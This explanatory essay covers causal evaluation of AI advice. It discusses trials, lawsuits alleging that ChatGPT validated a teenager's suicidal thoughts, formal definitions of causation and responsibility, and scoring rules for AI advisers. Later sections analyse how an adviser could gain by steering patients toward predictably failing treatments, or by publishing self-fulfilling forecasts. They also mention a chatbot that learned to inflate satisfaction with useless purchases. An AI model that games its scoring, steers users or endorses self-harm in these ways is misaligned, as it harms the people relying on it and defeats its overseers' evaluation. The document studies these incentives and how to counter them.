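In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright object that even a perfect experiment measures an effect only for the people who were in it. They argue that a programme works only together with other local conditions, which they call support factors, and that a trial's average effect does not reveal what those conditions are. They also stress that randomisation balances groups only on average, so the groups in a single trial can be unbalanced, as they were in the AI Consult trial.

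Almost every child in Busia had worms, but the World Health Organization recommends mass deworming wherever more than 20% do. If only infected children benefit, and the effect on each is the same everywhere, the 14% gain in consumption would shrink to about 3% in a place with 20% infection. That might still be worthwhile because the drugs are cheap, but the Kenyan trial cannot confirm it. According to Hamory and colleagues, the earlier ten-year follow-up found no clear link between local infection levels and the size of the benefit, but it had limited power to detect one.

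Defenders of experiments reply that the same objection applies to every kind of study. An observational estimate from Busia would be just as local, and might be wrong about Busia as well. Defenders also recommend repeating trials in different places to measure directly how much the effects vary. In 2017 Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster, then at J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, proposed that policymakers break a programme into steps and ask which ones depend on local facts. For deworming, policymakers would not need a new trial to find out whether the drug kills worms, but they would check how common worms are, whether children attend school, and whether teachers can hand out the tablets.

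This answers much of the objection when people understand why a programme works, as they largely do with deworming drugs. It helps less with the Millennium Villages, which introduced dozens of measures together, so no comparison could separate their effects. AI advice is closer to the Millennium Villages, because an assistant's effect may depend on the language, the user's income, the other help available and the model behind it, and evaluators often do not know which of these matters most.

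### What changes when the programme is an AI model

Development organisations have begun to adapt these methods to AI. The Agency Fund, which finances and advises non-profit groups, and the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, have promoted a four-level approach. Evaluators check whether the model gives accurate and safe answers, whether people use the product, whether it changes what users think and do, and whether it improves outcomes such as health or income. J-PAL works mainly on the last level, as in its planned pilot with businesswomen in Pakistan.

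Testing in this order saves money, because a chatbot that gives wrong answers or that nobody opens does not need a two-year trial. But success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. In Penda's clinics, better decisions did not measurably improve health, and the Kenyan business owners used their assistant but did not earn more on average.

Long-run evaluation is harder for AI advice than for deworming, partly because the product keeps changing. A deworming tablet today works in much the same way as one from 1998, so the 20-year result is still relevant to what governments should buy. By the time anyone had followed a chatbot's users for 20 years, its developer would have replaced the model many times. Such a study could still show whether early advice has lasting consequences, but it would be a poor guide to the newest model.

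Randomisation has become much easier. The deworming team had to work with 75 schools, whereas a messaging service can assign each new user to one version or another with a line of code. If half of users normally complete some step, such as booking a vaccination, about 39,000 people in each group are enough to detect a rise to 51%. A large service might recruit that many in days and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

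These quick tests usually compare a new version with the old one. A long series of small improvements does not show that the service is better than nothing, because every group had some version of it. To learn that, an organisation has to withhold the service from a randomly chosen group, or delay their access as the charity in Busia did. Either is harder to justify for a chatbot, because the charity did not have enough money to reach every school at once, while an organisation can often add another user for almost nothing.

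Keeping the comparison group separate is also harder with AI advice. Fewer than 5% of pupils in the waiting schools took deworming drugs, but people without access to one chatbot can use another, which would shrink the measured effect.

Cheap randomisation does not make it cheaper to find people again. An organisation that expects to care about long-run effects would need to record at the start who was assigned to what, which model version they used, how to reach them and whether they agree to later contact. This information costs little to collect at the time, and the Millennium Villages show how difficult it is to reconstruct afterwards. Even with these records, sending someone to look for users who have changed their number or moved to another city is still expensive.

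## Lawsuits over chatbot conversations: one cause among many

A government can fund deworming without knowing which children it helped, because an average effect is enough for that decision, but a court has to decide what happened to one person. Since August 2025, dozens of people have sued OpenAI over deaths and other harm that followed conversations with ChatGPT. To win damages for a death, a family must show that the chatbot helped cause it, although illness, other people and the user's own choices may have contributed too. Philosophers and computer scientists call the problem of identifying what caused a particular event the problem of actual causation.

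### The state of the cases

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February 2026. The California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine v. OpenAI among the cases. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or worsened users' mental health in other ways.

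By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, as Focal News reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families could not use strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer liable for a defect even if it was careful. They could still claim negligence, but either claim requires proof of causation. News coverage up to early December mentions no verdict or ruling on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

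Two further suits concern a man named Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. The executor of his mother's estate sued in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let the federal suit continue alongside the state one, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. A jury could find that ChatGPT contributed to one of these deaths but not the other, because whether each would have happened without ChatGPT is a separate question.

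Nine states have also sued, Florida in June 2026 and eight others in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. Since that accusation concerns what the company told the public, those states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

### What each side says caused Adam Raine's death

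California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, so the Raines do not have to show that ChatGPT was the only cause. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* for the family alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him information that contributed to his death. It also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

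The lawyers also rely on timing. They say OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. This is a before-and-after comparison of one person, so it has the same weakness as the first Millennium Villages evaluation. The change in ChatGPT may have deepened his distress, growing distress may have led him to use it more, or both.

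OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, that it had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it other people ignored his requests for help. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reported that OpenAI also cited misuse of ChatGPT as a possible cause. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

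Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that Adam would have died without ChatGPT, but most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide. Other people's failure to respond would not rule out ChatGPT as a cause, because a death can have several causes, each necessary. The referrals are evidence that ChatGPT often gave sound advice, but a user can get good advice in one message and harmful advice in another, and a count of referrals cannot show which advice affected Adam.

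Whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death depends on what it is compared with, as Holland argued about causes in general. The Raines' claim about defective design compares the ChatGPT that Adam used with a version that would have ended such conversations. Their claim about missing warnings compares it with the same chatbot and better-informed parents. Neither claim compares it with having no chatbot. Even if ChatGPT did Adam more good than harm overall, a safer version might have kept him alive.

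OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selected parts of Adam's chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts. Few evaluators of advice see such a complete record of what an adviser and a user wrote. But the transcripts cannot show what Adam would have done after a different reply.

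### From an average effect to one person

Lawyers distinguish general causation, which is whether something can cause a kind of harm, from specific causation, which is whether it caused the harm in the case before the court. Studies of many users, such as the British trial of personal advice, mostly provide evidence about general causation.

A count of deaths among users establishes neither. The Raines' lawyers quote Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. Altman started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, the same share as in the world's population. The calculation would give the same result whether ChatGPT caused many deaths, prevented many or had no effect.

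Suppose, then, that a large and fair comparison found some serious harm in 3 of every 1,000 people who received a kind of advice and 2 of every 1,000 who did not. The average effect is one extra case per 1,000 people. A court would want to know something else, which is how likely it is that a person who got the advice and came to harm would have been unharmed without it. This is the probability of necessity:

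PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | the person got the advice and was harmed)

Here Y₀ is the potential outcome without the advice, coded as 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. The group figures do not determine this probability. For 1,000 people, the two extremes that fit the figures are:

| | Advice never prevents harm | Advice prevents as much harm as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed with or without the advice | 2 | 0 |
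| Harmed only with the advice | 1 | 3 |
| Harmed only without the advice | 0 | 2 |
| Unharmed either way | 997 | 995 |

In both columns, 3 people come to harm with the advice and 2 without it. In the first, the advice was necessary for one of the 3 cases of harm, so the probability is 1/3. In the second, it was necessary for all 3, so the probability is 1. If p₁ is the risk with the advice and p₀ the risk without it, the general bounds are

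(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − p₀)/p₁

The lower bound is zero if the advice does not raise the average risk. *Causality in the Can* (2024) gives related bounds for the share of a whole population in whom a cause is both necessary and sufficient for the outcome. In the example, that share is between 1 and 3 per 1,000. Dividing it by the 3 per 1,000 who are harmed when given the advice again gives a range from one third to one.

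These bounds assume no confounding, which is doubtful for chatbot users because people in distress ask different questions and get different answers. They also assume that one user's advice doesn't affect another user's outcome, that everyone's advice was similar enough to count as one treatment, and that researchers know both risks exactly. Even detecting a difference between 2 and 3 per 1,000 would take about 39,000 people in each group. "Harm" must also have a time limit, because advice can bring forward something that would have happened later anyway.

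### "More likely than not" and the doubling of risk

In most civil cases, plaintiffs must show that their claim is more likely true than not. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) explains that people often take a probability of necessity of at least 50% to meet this standard. It cites a Californian case about silicone breast implants in which a federal court required a doubling of risk to prove specific causation. This requirement follows from the lower bound on the probability of necessity, 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio p₁/p₀. The bound is exactly 50% when the risk doubles, but only 33% in the example, where the risk ratio is 1.5.

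If the comparison is fair, a risk ratio above 2 is enough to show that the harm probably wouldn't have happened without the advice. But a lower ratio doesn't show that the harm probably would have happened anyway, unless the advice never prevents harm. If ChatGPT's referrals save some users while other replies endanger others, the two effects partly cancel out in the average, and the probability that a harmed user would otherwise have been safe is higher than the minimum implied by the risk ratio. A company that proved its chatbot saved many lives would therefore weaken the argument that a low risk ratio clears it.

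The answer can also change when a court looks at people more like the plaintiff. In this invented population of 10,000, the overall risks are the same as before:

| | People | Harmed with the advice | Harmed without it | Lower bound on PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier illness | 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 10% |
| No earlier illness | 9,000 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 30 | 20 | 33% |

The overall figure of 33% describes neither group. By emphasizing Adam's history, OpenAI in effect argues for using a row like the first, in which most of the harm might have happened anyway. But one can always narrow the group further, until no data remain. An earlier illness also doesn't always raise the risk from other causes so much. Advice might be especially dangerous to people who are already ill, in which case the bound for them would be higher.

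Records of people who chose for themselves can sometimes narrow the range further. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, imagine a lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. Based on the trial alone, the probability that the drug was necessary for a user's death could be as low as 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of people chose the drug. Of those, 2 in 1,000 died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who avoided it.

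Combined with the trial, the second set of figures proves that the drug was necessary for both deaths among the people who chose it, although on their own these figures seem to favour the manufacturer. The trial implies that if nobody took the drug, 28 of 2,000 people would die. The 1,000 people who avoided it account for all 28 deaths, so none of the 1,000 who chose it would have died without it. The figures are invented, and real data would rarely give such a clear answer. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) offers another way to narrow the range, by using what researchers know about how some of the variables affect each other.

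Either method would ideally start from a trial, but nobody could ethically run one to test whether chatbots contribute to suicide. Courts will have to rely more on transcripts, medical records, witnesses and experts' judgement of what a particular person would have done without the chatbot.

### When the but-for test fails

Under the usual legal test of causation, a defendant's conduct is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose an AI model tells a gardener to use the wrong weedkiller and her roses die. The test gives the sensible answer that the advice was a cause, because without it she would have used another product and the roses would have lived.

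The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. For example, a chatbot and a friend might both advise Ben to put his savings into a company that later goes bankrupt, when either recommendation alone would have persuaded him. If only one of them had stayed silent, he would still have lost his money because of the other. Neither recommendation passes the test, although Ben would have kept his savings if both had stayed silent.

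Lawyers have long known about this problem. California's standard jury instructions tell jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, but judges leave that sentence out when independent causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed asking instead whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The chatbot's advice meets this test because the advice, Ben's trust in it and the company's collapse were together sufficient, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the advice.

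### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned this kind of reasoning into a formal definition, which they first published in 2001 and later revised. An analyst begins by writing an equation for how each event depends on others. In Ben's case, let C be 1 if the chatbot recommends the company, F be 1 if the friend does, and L be 1 if Ben loses his savings. The equation for L is

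L = 1 if C = 1 or F = 1, and 0 otherwise

Under the definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

- Both the event and the outcome happened.
- There is some way of fixing other variables under which the outcome depends on the event. Changing the event would then prevent the outcome, and restoring it would bring the outcome back.
- No part of the event is enough by itself to meet the second condition.

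To test the chatbot's advice, an analyst fixes F at 0, so that the friend says nothing. Ben then loses his savings if the chatbot recommends the company and keeps them if it does not. The chatbot's advice is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the friend's. The full definition limits which variables an analyst may fix and at what values, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause. Halpern's stricter 2015 version allows analysts to fix variables only at their actual values. Under that version, the two recommendations together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

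Both versions handle cases in which one cause prevents another from acting. Suppose the friend planned to recommend the company that evening but said nothing after learning that Ben had already invested on the chatbot's advice. Under the but-for test, the chatbot's advice is again not a cause, because the friend would have persuaded Ben instead. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, the analyst can hold fixed the fact that the friend said nothing. Ben would then have kept his savings without the chatbot's advice, so that advice, rather than the friend's planned recommendation, caused the loss.

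The result depends on the equations, which are often what the parties disagree about. OpenAI and the Raines could accept every part of the definition and still disagree about whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently. The definition can also count too many causes. If the equations include everyone who could have intervened but did not, each failure to intervene may count as a cause. Halpern's later paper *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) therefore ranks situations by how normal they are, so that departures from what people usually do, or should do, count for more. This brings the definition closer to ordinary judgement, but the parties may then disagree about what is normal.

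### Degree of responsibility

An event either is or is not an actual cause, but causes can differ in how much they seem to matter. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, the result already depends on each of the six winning votes, so k is 0 and each voter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive. Each voter's responsibility is then 1/6.

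In Ben's case, the loss would depend on the chatbot after one change, the friend saying nothing, so the chatbot's responsibility is 1/2. Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of the outcome. They total 6 for the six voters in the close election and about 1.8 for the eleven in the other. The measure also doesn't account for how likely the changes are, so the chatbot's responsibility would be 1/2 even if the friend were certain to recommend the company.

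Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected when it acted, given what it knew. Suppose a human adviser is the only person to recommend the company, and Ben would not otherwise have invested. If the company goes bankrupt, the adviser's responsibility for the loss is 1. His degree of blame is 0.1 if he had good reason to put the chance of bankruptcy at 10%, and 0.9 if he had seen accounts that implied a 90% chance. The loss and his responsibility for it are the same in both cases. Judging him by blame avoids the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, but it requires evidence about what the adviser knew, such as an AI company's internal safety reports.

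### Dividing harm with Shapley values

Evaluators sometimes want to divide the total harm into shares, one for each cause. In October 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. An evaluator might ask how much the alleged advice and her existing illness each contributed to her death.

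An invented example has three factors. A chatbot recommends an unsuitable dietary supplement (A), the user accepts its recommendations without checking them (C), and the user has an existing kidney condition (E). The percentage of people who need hospital treatment within a year depends on which factors are present:

| Factors present | Risk of hospital treatment |
|---|---|
| None, A only, C only | 0% |
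| E only, A and E, C and E | 10% |
| A and C | 30% |
| A, C and E | 60% |

Removing the bad advice when all three factors are present lowers the risk from 60% to 10%, so its but-for effect is 50 percentage points. Removing the unchecked acceptance has the same effect, and removing the kidney condition lowers the risk by 30 points. These effects add up to 130 points, more than twice the total risk, because the sum counts harm that requires several factors once for each of those factors.

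In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the gains from cooperation among a group of players. Applied to harm, his method adds the factors one at a time, records how much each raises the risk, and averages over every possible order:

| Order in which factors are added | Added by A | Added by C | Added by E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, E | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| A, E, C | 0 | 50 | 10 |
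| C, A, E | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C, E, A | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| E, A, C | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| E, C, A | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 21.7 | 21.7 | 16.7 |

Before rounding, the averages add up to 60. Splitting each joint effect equally gives the same result. The kidney condition alone adds 10 points to the risk. The advice and its acceptance together add 30, or 15 each. All three factors together add 20 points more than the sum of these effects, which adds 6.7 to each factor's share.

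Shapley proved that only this method meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, factors with identical effects get equal shares, a factor that never changes the risk gets nothing, and the shares for two separate harms can be added together. The method requires an estimate of the causal effect of every combination of factors. Three factors make eight combinations, and ten would make 1,024, many of which would not appear in any records. Somebody must also define the absence of bad advice, since no advice and good advice could lead to different risks.

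### Why the shares are not blame

The shares depend on how an analyst lists the factors. Suppose she replaces C with two separate failures, not asking a doctor and not asking a pharmacist, and the advice is harmful only if both occur. The 30 points are now split three ways and the 20 points four ways, so each of the four factors gets 15 points. The advice's share falls from 21.7 to 15, although the advice and the risk are unchanged. A defendant could reduce its share by naming more things that other people failed to do.

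Blame also depends on facts that the calculation leaves out. The kidney condition gets 16.7 points, though an illness can't be blamed for anything. The developer gets 21.7 points whether it concealed a known danger or could not have foreseen it. The user's share would be the same whether the user was a child or a pharmacist who should have known better.

A court also cannot compare the shares with the "more likely than not" standard. The advice's share is only 36% of the total risk, yet among people with all three factors who come to harm, the probability that they would have been unharmed without the advice is at least (60 − 10)/60, or 83%. The corresponding probability is also at least 83% for unchecked acceptance and at least 50% for the kidney condition. These probabilities do not have to add up to 100%, because the same harm can depend on all three factors.

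California juries divide fault into percentages, and each defendant generally pays for losses such as grief and suffering only in proportion to its share. The jury bases these percentages on its judgement of how people behaved, not on an average over possible orders. OpenAI's arguments about misuse and other people's failure to help could therefore reduce what it pays, even if a jury finds that ChatGPT was a cause.

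### Failures in teams of AI agents

The same questions arise when several AI agents fail at a shared task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues collected records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the decisive error in each record, which the researchers define as the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. The researchers then tested whether language models could find the same error from the records. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

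Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* reported better results from making the model reason explicitly about counterfactuals. The model had to propose a cause, describe the smallest correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. On one part of the same dataset, it found the right step 47% of the time, compared with 17% for the earlier approach. These scores measure agreement with human annotators, who also had to guess what would have happened after a correction.

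Choosing the earliest decisive error is a convention, and it can hide a second failure. Suppose one agent writes down a wrong figure and a second agent, assigned to check it, misses the error. Correcting either agent's mistake would have prevented the failure, but the rule attributes it entirely to the first agent. A developer following the rule would try to make the first agent more accurate and might never fix the check. In the supplement example, the same rule would count only the chatbot's error and leave out the lack of checking.

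*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, by Stelios Triantafyllou and colleagues, divides the effect instead. It estimates how the outcome would have differed if one agent had acted differently. It separates the part of this effect that passes through other agents' later decisions from the part that passes through changes in the environment, then uses Shapley values to divide the first part among the agents. One test simulated sepsis treatment, where an AI system recommended treatments and a clinician could override them. A bad recommendation does harm partly because the clinician fails to override it, so the method attributes part of that effect to the clinician. The method needs a causal model of how everyone would have reacted, which is available in a simulation but usually not in a hospital.

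Developers of AI agents can test the effect of a suspected error in a way that courts cannot. If they save the state of the whole system before the error, they can correct the error, run the system again many times and count how often the task now succeeds. In a lawsuit over a chatbot conversation, this method could show how a different version of the chatbot would have replied, but not how the person would have responded.

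## Proposals for rewarding an adviser when only one option is tried

Nobody can rerun a user's decision, but a developer can try to reward an adviser so that honest advice earns the highest reward. This is easy for weather forecasts, which do not affect the rain. It is much harder when a forecast determines which option someone tries, because nobody can then observe the outcome of the other option.

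### How an adviser gains by steering

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is strictly proper if a forecaster can expect the best score only by reporting what she believes. Squared error is an example. If the chance of rain is 60%, a forecast of p has an expected loss of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is lowest when p is 60%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes the forecast cannot affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

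Suppose a patient asks an AI adviser about two treatments, A and B. A works 5% of the time and B works 60% of the time, and the adviser has accurate estimates of both rates. The patient tries whichever treatment the adviser forecasts is more likely to work, and the developer scores only the forecast for that treatment.

| Forecasts | Treatment tried | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for A, 60% for B (honest) | B | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
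| 5% for A, 0% for B (false) | A | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |

The false report cuts the adviser's loss by four-fifths because A's failure is so easy to predict, but it also lowers the patient's chance of success from 60% to 5%. The records will not reveal that the report was false, because they will contain only a correct 5% forecast for treatment A and no results for B.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the formula cannot solve this problem in general. As Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*, they showed that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric rule (one that does not treat some outcomes as better than others) reliably gets a single adviser to reveal which option is best.

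Ordinary training on past data does not reward steering directly, because the outcomes are already fixed. But Hudson lists several other ways steering could arise, including economic competition. If users keep whichever adviser has been more accurate, they may favour one that steers them towards predictable failures, even if nobody designed it to.

For some advice, the outcome shows how every option would have turned out. If an adviser recommends an umbrella, the weather shows whether the advice was good even if the user leaves the umbrella at home. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score for such cases, which uses the actual outcome to value the recommended action, whether or not anyone took it. The score does not help with the two treatments, because B's result can be observed only if somebody takes B.

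### Giving every option a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), proposed choosing at random, with some chance for every option, and dividing each score by the chance of the option tried. If A has chance d and B has chance 1 − d, the expected loss is

d × (loss on A)/d + (1 − d) × (loss on B)/(1 − d) = loss on A + loss on B

The chances of each option being tried cancel out, so the adviser gains nothing by changing them. Honest forecasts now have a total expected loss of 0.0475 + 0.24 = 0.2875. Falsely forecasting 0% for B raises the total to 0.0475 + 0.6 = 0.6475, because B works 60% of the time. The importance weights in the sepsis studies divide by a probability for the same reason.

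Chen and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can make honest reports about every option strictly best unless every option has some chance of being tried. If two advisers disagree only about an option that nobody will ever try, any given report earns both of them the same expected score, so the rule cannot make it strictly best for each to report their own belief.

Under this remedy, some people get the worse option on purpose. Making that rarer makes the largest penalties bigger:

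| Chance of the option with the lower forecast | Patients who succeed if forecasts are honest | Largest possible loss on one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5% | 10 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 59.9% | 1,000 |

Rare penalties are a weak deterrent in practice. If B has a 1% chance of being tried, an adviser who falsely reports 0% for B loses 100 points whenever a patient tries B and it works, which happens in 0.6% of decisions. The adviser has a 55% chance of avoiding this loss over 100 decisions. Its average loss would then be about 0.05, compared with about 0.24 for an honest adviser in a typical run. A developer comparing the two over 100 decisions would therefore prefer the dishonest one more often than not. The proof assumes that the adviser cares only about its expected score, however rare the large losses are.

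Random choice is easiest to justify when the options have similar success rates. If A worked 55% of the time instead of 5%, giving it a 10% chance of being chosen would lower the overall success rate by only half a percentage point. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and that training an AI system on very small chances would take enormous amounts of data.

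### Giving the adviser a share of the result

A later article by Chen and colleagues also considers asking a single expert simply to recommend an action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer identify the payment schemes that lead such an expert to recommend the best option and honestly forecast its result. All of these schemes are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the outcome.

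One such rule pays

score = m × y − m²/2

where m is the forecast for the recommended option and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The adviser in effect buys m shares that each pay 1 on success, at a price that rises with each share. If the true chance is q, the expected score is mq − m²/2, which is highest when m equals q and is then q²/2. Honestly recommending B earns 0.18 on average and honestly recommending A earns about 0.001. Recommending A with a false forecast of 60% loses 0.15. The patient can always follow the recommendation, so nobody has to try a bad option at random.

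This doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm, because the rule rewards success and so is not symmetric. Somebody must therefore value every outcome in advance, which Hudson considers difficult in general. If the score depends on what users report, the adviser might gain by influencing the reports, as the shopping chatbot did when it learned to raise satisfaction with useless purchases.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that their rules can strictly reward honesty about the expected value of the recommended option, but not about the rest of the forecast. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the expected value is the chance of success, which gives the whole forecast for that option. But if a drug might cure a patient, do nothing or cause a severe reaction, the adviser has no strict incentive to give the right chance of a reaction. An extra reward for accuracy about that chance would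 favour drugs whose effects are easy to predict. When there are several experts, the payments must also not let any of them profit from failure, because that would give them a reason to recommend badly.

A share in results also brings back the incentive to pick easy cases. Under the formula above, a case with a 90% chance of success earns the adviser 0.405, more than twice as much as one with a 60% chance, so an adviser with limited time would turn away the harder case.

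### Forecasts that make themselves come true

In the treatment example, the forecast affects the outcome only through the patient's choice. A public forecast can also change the outcome directly, and a scoring rule may then reward the change. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes a probability p, the true probability becomes

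p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts of a bank run, 10%, 60% and 90%, match the probability that results from announcing them. An honest forecaster could choose any of them, and under squared error 10% and 90% have the same expected loss, 0.09. But announcing that a run is certain scores best, because it makes a run 94.6% likely and so has an expected loss of only 0.054. The best-scoring forecast is therefore slightly inaccurate and helps to ruin the bank.

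Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public. In their simulations with squared error, the gap was often more than 5 to 10 percentage points. They can design rules that make the gap as small as they like when there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, but they show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. In a model with two outcomes and audits, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation.

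Retraining a forecaster until it is performatively stable also removes that reward, but the forecaster could still settle on 90% for the bank run instead of 10%.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a different way to remove the influence, which they call a counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. Occasionally, at random, their system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. If people see the answer, the oracle scores zero whatever happens. It can therefore earn points only when its answer influenced nobody, so its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

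They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the network learns to forecast 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true when published. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, as the design implies.

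This makes the oracle a poor guide to what happens when people act on its advice. In potential-outcomes notation, it forecasts Y₀, the outcome without the advice, while a patient choosing a treatment also needs Y₁, the outcome with it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle can usefully answer whether a treatment works only if somebody tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. For the two treatments, some patients in the hidden cases would have to get A and others B, which brings back much of the drawback of Chen's method. The evaluators also must not put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, because the first might then forecast what happens when people read the second one's answer.

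*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only inside the AI system's planning model. Nobody has to withhold a real answer, but the forecast depends on how well the model represents a world without that answer.

For questions that require action, such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in their outcomes. The random project provides the missing comparison. This method requires trying two options at once, which is usually impossible when choosing between treatments for one patient.

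### Two advisers who compete

Hudson's own proposal is to ask two or more advisers and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. With two advisers, one's gain is exactly the other's loss. For each option, the patient uses the more favourable of the two forecasts, then takes the option that looks best. If both advisers give an honest 5% for A, the treatment example works out as follows:

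| First adviser's forecast for B | Second adviser's forecast for B | Treatment tried | First adviser's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | B | 0 |
| 0% | 60% | B | 0.24 − 0.60 = −0.36 |
| 0% | 0% | A | 0 |

Steering the patient to an easier option no longer helps an adviser, because it makes the other adviser's task easier too. If both advisers report 0% for B, either can gain 0.36 by reporting the truth instead. Overstating A doesn't help either. An adviser who claims that A works 90% of the time will get the patient to try it, but will then lose about 0.72 to an honest rival.

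Hudson proves that the patient ends up with the best option whenever neither adviser can gain by changing its forecasts, and that among symmetric rules only this kind of competition has that property. The proof assumes that both advisers know the true chances. If both believe that B never works, neither has reason to correct the other, the patient tries A, and B's 60% success rate remains undiscovered. Competition therefore removes the incentive to mislead but does not reveal how the untried option would have turned out. Choosing at random also removes that incentive and allows both options to be tried, but it sometimes gives a patient the worse one.

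### The dispute over conditional markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast. A conditional market refunds all bets unless someone makes a particular decision. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1999 that organisations could decide what to do by comparing prices in these markets, and he later called government by this method futarchy.

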